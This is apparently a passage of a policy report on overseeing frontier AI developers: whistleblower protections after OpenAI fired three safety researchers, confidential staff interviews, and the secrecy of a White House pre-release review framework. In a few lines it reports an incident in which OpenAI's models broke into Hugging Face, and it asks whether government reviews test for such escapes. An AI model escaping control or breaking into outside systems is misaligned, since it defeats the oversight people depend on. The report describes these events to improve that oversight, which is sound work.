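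On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three of its safety researchers. They had allegedly passed confidential material to an outside AI safety group. A week later, the three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

OpenAI replied that an investigation had found that the three fired safety researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company gave no further details.

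OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate its models' break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak says he was told that he was dismissed for the way he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

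The public can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policy. Both accounts may be partly true, because an employee can break a real rule while doing work his manager asked for, and a company can enforce a rule more strictly against people who annoy it. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what information its staff share, even with an evaluator it has invited. But if the rules on talking to that evaluator were unclear, other staff probably learned from the dismissals to say as little as possible.

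*OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes a letter in which the researchers express concern that communications about the firings "have made our former colleagues afraid to speak". Nobody outside OpenAI has measured the effect, and recently dismissed employees are not neutral witnesses to a company's culture. Officials could find out more by asking the remaining staff in private.

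### Legal channels and their gaps

American employers can generally dismiss staff for any reason that no law forbids, and no general US law protects whistleblowers at private companies. An employee's protection depends on which specific law, if any, covers what they disclose.

| | Who can use it | What they can report | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Excludes most other staff |
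| EU AI Office's whistleblower tool | People who work with a model provider | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | Offers little protection against dismissal outside the EU |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, security weaknesses, and substantial dangers even if lawful | Is not in force |
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Anyone | A suspected violation of law | Does not stop dismissal |

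SB 53 is valuable because it protects some employees who report dangers that break no law. An employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger is real, and can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. An engineer who trains models but isn't responsible for safety may be the first to learn of a dangerous capability, and this part of the act wouldn't protect her. California's general whistleblower law would protect her only if she reported something illegal.

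SB 53 probably doesn't cover what Korbak told METR, even if his account is entirely correct, because METR is a private organisation and isn't on the act's list of recipients. This gap matters because governments increasingly expect private auditors to examine AI companies. Legislators could close it by protecting staff who answer questions from an evaluator appointed by the company or by law.

Gao describes three reporting channels. The EU AI Office's tool offers confidentiality to people who work with AI providers, while the other two take complaints from the public and from companies that build on a provider's models. An EU directive also forbids retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. But national authorities and courts in Europe enforce it, and they could do little for an engineer dismissed in San Francisco. The directive also covers breaches of law rather than danger in general.

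Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees who report a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Employees who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court, and could get back their jobs and twice the pay they lost. Their employment contracts could not waive these rights. Congress had not passed the bill when Sayidali and colleagues called for stronger federal protection in August 2026. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

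Existing US trade-secret law, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), gives people immunity from trade-secret claims for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It would let an employee show an official a confidential test result that proved the company had lied in a required filing. It wouldn't clearly cover the same result if the company had broken no law. It also doesn't mention foreign officials, so an American employee who sent a trade secret to the EU AI Office could not count on immunity.

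Even an employee who qualifies for the immunity may have to pay for a defence before a court applies it. In *Unum Group v. Loftus*, a federal court in Massachusetts refused in 2016 to dismiss a company's claim against an employee who had given its documents to his lawyer, because he had not yet proved that he met the conditions.

### Rewards for tips

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers for information under a programme Congress created in 2010. If original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower receives between 10% and 30% of the money collected. People can report anonymously if a lawyer represents them.

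In the year to September 2024 the SEC received about 25,000 tips and awarded $255 million to 47 people. More than 14,000 of the tips came from two people, so an agency that invites reports also needs a quick way to sort them. Only a small share of tips earn an award, and awards often come years after the tip.

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible violation to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations that they could be fired for discussing the interviews without permission from KBR's lawyers. The SEC had no evidence that the warning had stopped anyone, but it can act on the wording alone. The rule also applies to private companies, and in July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had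 broken it. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

However, the rule covers only reports of possible securities violations. It might apply if an AI company lied to investors about its safety tests, but might not if the company told them nothing about a dangerous model. A similar rule for AI could ban any contract that stops staff from discussing safety with named public bodies.

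The evidence that rewards improve detection is fairly good, though it comes from research on fraud. In a 2010 paper, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where they can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. Health-care fraud may also be easier for employees to spot, so rewards may not explain the whole difference.

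In 2021, Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos examined court decisions that had made whistleblower rewards more generous in some parts of the United States than in others. Larger rewards led to more whistleblower lawsuits, and the government joined a larger share of them, so the extra cases were not mostly worthless. British financial regulators had reviewed the American programmes in 2014 and found no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of disclosures.

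Rewards tied to fines would work poorly under current American AI laws. If California paid a whistleblower 30% of SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, the reward would be $300,000, far less than the equity Kokotajlo put at risk. There would also be no fine to share when the dangerous conduct was legal. It would be more useful to set up a public fund to replace the pay and equity people lost by making reports that officials had confirmed. The fund would also give staff less reason to exaggerate than a reward that grew with the fine.

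### False reports, leaks and candour

An honest employee can still mislead officials if she saw one alarming test of an early version but missed the later test that explained it. Other employees may resent a manager or own shares in a competitor. The best protection is for officials to start with a mild response, such as requesting a particular test record, which does little harm if the tip is wrong.

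Insiders' reports can also leak. A tip that describes a new training method would be valuable to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service, so an ordinary government inbox is a bad place to keep it. Employees should tell officials which records exist and where, and officials should read the sensitive ones at the company. Good official channels may even reduce leaks, because an employee who trusts the regulator has less reason to call a journalist.

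The harm to candour inside companies is harder to avoid. Safety staff need to write down half-formed worries and hear from researchers about unreleased models. If researchers expect every message to reach an official, they may share less, and the safety team will know less about the models it is meant to assess. That is the best argument for strict rules like those OpenAI says its researchers broke.

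But fear of dismissal also stops people from raising problems. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found in 2020 that American companies whose staff used internal reporting systems more faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. This is only a correlation, and well-run companies may encourage more reports. Still, it suggests that directors should worry if their staff report no problems.

Aviation has a good way to encourage people to report honest mistakes. Since 1976 pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential reports to NASA, which removes the names before analysing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. A similar rule would make researchers more willing to report that they had accidentally let a model reach the internet.

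### Routine confidential interviews

Whistleblower laws rely on one person deciding to take a large risk. Officials could instead interview many employees privately every few months as part of routine supervision, asking everyone the same questions. Employees who revealed something would then look the same as those who had nothing to reveal. An employee could also explain that she had to answer truthfully because lying to a federal official is a crime.

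Useful questions would be specific:

- What is the most capable model you have used this month?
- Which test of it would you run if you had another four weeks?
- Has anyone asked you to leave a result out of a report?
- Whom else should we talk to?

The number of interviews officials need depends on how many staff know about an undisclosed model. Suppose a company has 2,000 staff and 200 of them have used the model. If officials choose 30 people at random, the chance that at least one has used it is about 96%. If only half of those who know would admit it, the chance of hearing about it is still about 79%. But if just ten people know, the chance that a random sample of 30 includes at least one of them is only about 14%. Officials should therefore interview more people in the teams that train and test models. If all ten were in a team of 100, interviewing 30 people from that team would reach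 at least one of them about 98% of the time.

For the most sensitive questions, officials can use randomised response, a method the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965. In one version, each employee secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether the coin prompted a particular "yes", but officials can still estimate the share of employees whose true answer is "yes". If 120 of 200 employees answer "yes" to whether they have seen a manager suppress a test result, about 100 did so because of the coin. The other 20 are about a fifth of those who answered truthfully. The 95% confidence interval for that share is wide, from about 6% to 34%, so the method is better suited to deciding whether to investigate further than to proving anything.

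Interviews fail if staff don't feel free to talk. In January 2003 Hans Blix, who led the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq, reported that his team had asked 11 people in Baghdad for private interviews, but they would speak only at Iraq's monitoring directorate or with an Iraqi official present. Iraq turned out not to have the weapons the inspectors were looking for, so reluctance to talk privately is weak evidence of guilt on its own. AI staff would face similar but milder pressure if a company lawyer sat in the room. The law should let employees bring their own lawyer and keep the company's out.

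Officials also have to protect interviewees after the interviews. Suppose only three of the 30 people interviewed knew about a model. If an inspector asks for its test results the next morning, the company can narrow the source to those three. The inspector should wait, or ask for a wide range of records that includes those results. She may also find the model's name in a computing log, which lets her act without using the interview.

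Bank examiners already question staff routinely, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act would give private verifiers access to AI companies' employees. Neither arrangement guarantees privacy from the employer, so an AI law would have to guarantee it. Thirty one-hour interviews at each of six companies every quarter would take 720 hours a year, less than half of one official's working time, though preparing for them and checking the answers would take much longer.

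## Who checks the government's assessment

Officials learn a company's secrets through filings, tests and interviews, but the public still can't see this information. If officials misjudge a model, few people outside the government will be able to tell.

Suppose the NSA wrongly decides that a model falls below its classified threshold for hacking ability. The developer may be the only outsider who hears the result, and it has little reason to object because it can release the model sooner. If the NSA makes the opposite mistake, the developer will complain, but it can't show where the test went wrong without seeing the test. Mistakes that favor the company and leave a real danger undetected are therefore likely to go uncorrected the longest.

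### The halt to CAISI's reports

In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. According to Gizmodo, the pause was to last while agencies implemented Executive Order 14409. The pause does not seem to have covered guidance on methods, because CAISI has since published its draft on uplift studies.

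If the government releases no more than a classified verdict, outsiders cannot see how it was reached or decide whether to believe it. They could do both with CAISI's May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which showed how CAISI had estimated an eight-month gap.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected to the pause on 26 June. He argued in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had publicly exposed security flaws in DeepSeek's models that American businesses needed to know about. He also noted that the order lets the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Budd supported the NSA's new role and asked only that CAISI keep working alongside it and publish "to the extent possible". This request was modest, because keeping a hacking benchmark secret does not justify withholding a model's scores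 on public science questions.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished its voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official told reporters that just because things were unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

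The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft and sent edits, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). Other developers had to decide whether to volunteer for a review without having read its terms. Semafor reported industry concern that some would decline for that reason.

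In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the progressive Public Citizen. Their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), warned that a lack of accountability would probably make the public lose trust in the government.

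### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, had asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August. It used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives anyone a right to federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the White House, replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) requests the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of participants, and the criteria for giving anyone early access to a model, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

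The White House science office released 132 pages in mid-September, nearly all of them blacked out. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, received a copy. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) wrote that he had learned almost nothing except that two senior officials were involved in the discussions.

Protect Democracy narrowed its request on 15 September and reached an agreement with the government that month. But on 30 October the government refused to release the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. The table is based on the description in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

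| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy under another law), 5 (internal deliberation and legal advice) |
| A May draft of an executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved "trusted partners" | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential commercial information) |

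The government cited the draft order as its only record on the framework's legal authority, so the public can't read the legal basis either. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

### How good the government's grounds are

Exemption 1 covers only information that officials have properly classified, and in August an official implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may classify a document after someone requests it, but only at the direction of a senior official, one document at a time. The government would also have to explain why publishing rules it had discussed with several companies could cause "grave damage to national security".

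For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects details of threats and defences that companies share with it. The Act might cover parts of the government's correspondence, but it is a much weaker basis for withholding a set of rules that officials wrote themselves.

Exemption 5 fits the draft order well but fits the framework poorly if officials now follow it, because the Supreme Court held in 1975 that agencies cannot use the protection for internal deliberation to hide policies they have adopted. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request, argues in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that the agencies involved do not have executive privilege.

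Exemption 4 matters most for what AI companies submit. It covers trade secrets, and commercial or financial information "obtained from a person" that is privileged or confidential. From 1974, courts generally treated information as confidential if publishing it was likely to cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much money individual shops took in food stamps. Six justices held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. They did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary. The other three would still have required some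 genuine harm to the owner's business.

The ruling makes it much easier for agencies to withhold AI companies' submissions. If a developer keeps a test score private and CAISI promises to keep it private too, the score meets both conditions even if publishing it would do the developer no harm. However, a 2016 law allows agencies to withhold most exempt records only if they foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court therefore asked whether publishing a drug company's trial data would harm the company's commercial interests, and concluded that it would.

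Exemption 4 also requires that the information come from outside the government. After the 2008 financial crisis, Bloomberg asked the Federal Reserve for details of its emergency loans to banks. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Federal Reserve had not obtained these details from the banks, because it had made the lending decisions itself. An AI developer's list of customers is ordinary confidential information, but the government's decision to approve some of those customers as trusted partners looks more like the Federal Reserve's loans. By the same reasoning, scores from tests that officials run themselves may fall outside the exemption unless the scores reveal something the developer supplied.

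Exemption 8 of the US Freedom of Information Act covers bank examination reports, but no exemption specifically covers AI examiners' reports. Legislators who want AI examiners to keep their findings confidential should therefore write one into the law.

A judge can read withheld documents in private and can reject a vague explanation for withholding them. In a 2025 case summarised by the Department of Justice (2025), a court held that "conclusory statements" could not justify withholding intelligence records under Exemptions 1 and 3 of the Freedom of Information Act. But courts usually defer to officials on national security, so Protect Democracy could still lose.

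Even if it wins, the records may arrive too late to be much use. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the government's backlog of requests reached a record in fiscal year 2025, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer a simple one. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 about five months after Fable 5, so an answer that slow could describe the review of a model its developer had already replaced.

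### What secrecy protects and what it hides

The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* points out that a published framework could tell adversaries what reviewers do and don't check. Developers might also train for a test they had seen, and companies may share less if they expect publication. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* calls the order's confidentiality protections "critical" for developers worried about public records requests and espionage.

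These are good reasons to protect test questions, unrepaired software flaws and a company's internal results, but weak reasons to hide who conducts a review, how long it takes or how a company can challenge the result. A hacker gains little from knowing the timetable, and a developer can't use it to train a model to pass the tests. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works".

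Secrecy also prevents outsiders from correcting mistakes. Within about six weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had published a technical report on it, and two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had published an analysis based on roughly 1,300 transcripts. Protect Democracy points out that outside evaluators still can't tell whether the government's review tests for this kind of escape. If it doesn't, they can't know to suggest adding such a test.

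Companies that edited the draft also have a better idea than others of what evidence to prepare. The Next Web reports that the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its briefings. The framework reportedly excludes open models, so some of these developers may not need to prepare yet. But if officials extend it to open models, as they have considered doing, those developers would have less time to prepare.

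Secrecy leaves room for political pressure and rival companies to influence decisions. In June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the department apparently acted because another company had warned it about a loophole in the models' safeguards. A competitor's evidence needs particularly careful checking, though this warning may have been accurate and well meant.

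Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of previously playing companies against each other and retaliating against AI companies. Nobody has shown publicly that it chose trusted partners that way. But without published criteria, even officials who chose fairly would struggle to prove it. The CIA had this problem in 1956, when it correctly lowered its bomber estimate but could not tell Congress why.

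### Checks that keep the secrets

The easiest improvement would be to publish the criteria for reviewing models and keep the test questions secret. Bank supervisors have done something similar for years, publishing their stress test scenarios while keeping parts of their models confidential. AI officials could also publish how many models they reviewed, how many exceeded the threshold, how long each review took and how often they later changed a decision. None of this would reveal a test question or a company's methods.

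Legislators with access to classified material could check individual decisions. Congress's intelligence committees have long done this kind of work. In 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that most of the key judgements in the 2002 intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons had overstated the evidence or lacked support. The correction was valuable but came more than a year after the invasion. To catch mistakes sooner, the committees would need staff who can read test transcripts while a review is still open.

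Inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from within and report to Congress, have exposed failures in bank supervision, including missed chances to examine JPMorgan's trading office. For AI, they could hire cleared experts to repeat a sample of an agency's reviews. If the agency got four of its 40 decisions about models wrong in a year, a random sample of ten would include at least one of the wrong decisions about 70% of the time. But inspectors general need protection from the president as well as from the agency. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, and a judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

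Another possibility is a second assessor. The European Medicines Agency appoints two teams, normally from different countries, to assess a new drug. The intelligence exercise known as Team B shows how a second assessment can go wrong, because most of its members had made up their minds before they saw the evidence.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives a detailed proposal for a second assessor of AI models. The federation objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research and development centres, which work mainly for the government. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

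These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and because their outside work is limited, they don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when approving cloud services through the federal programme FedRAMP. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. It accepts that adding another assessor would take time and money but considers this manageable.

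The proposal would make assessors independent of AI companies, but less so of the agencies they were checking. The NSA sponsors one of the suggested centres, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. A centre that criticised its sponsor's benchmark might worry about its next contract, much as a private auditor worries about losing a client. An assessor funded by another department, such as one of the Energy Department's national laboratories, would be freer to disagree.

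The second assessor also needs its own tests. Suppose the NSA's review misses a dangerous capability 20% of the time. If another team missed it equally often but made independent mistakes, both would miss it only 4% of the time. But if three-quarters of the NSA's misses came from a flaw in the benchmark, such as stopping every attempt too early, and both teams used that benchmark, they would both miss the capability at least 15% of the time.

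The NSA could keep the final say and still benefit from a second assessor's opinion. If the two had to record every disagreement, an inspector general would know which decisions to examine first.
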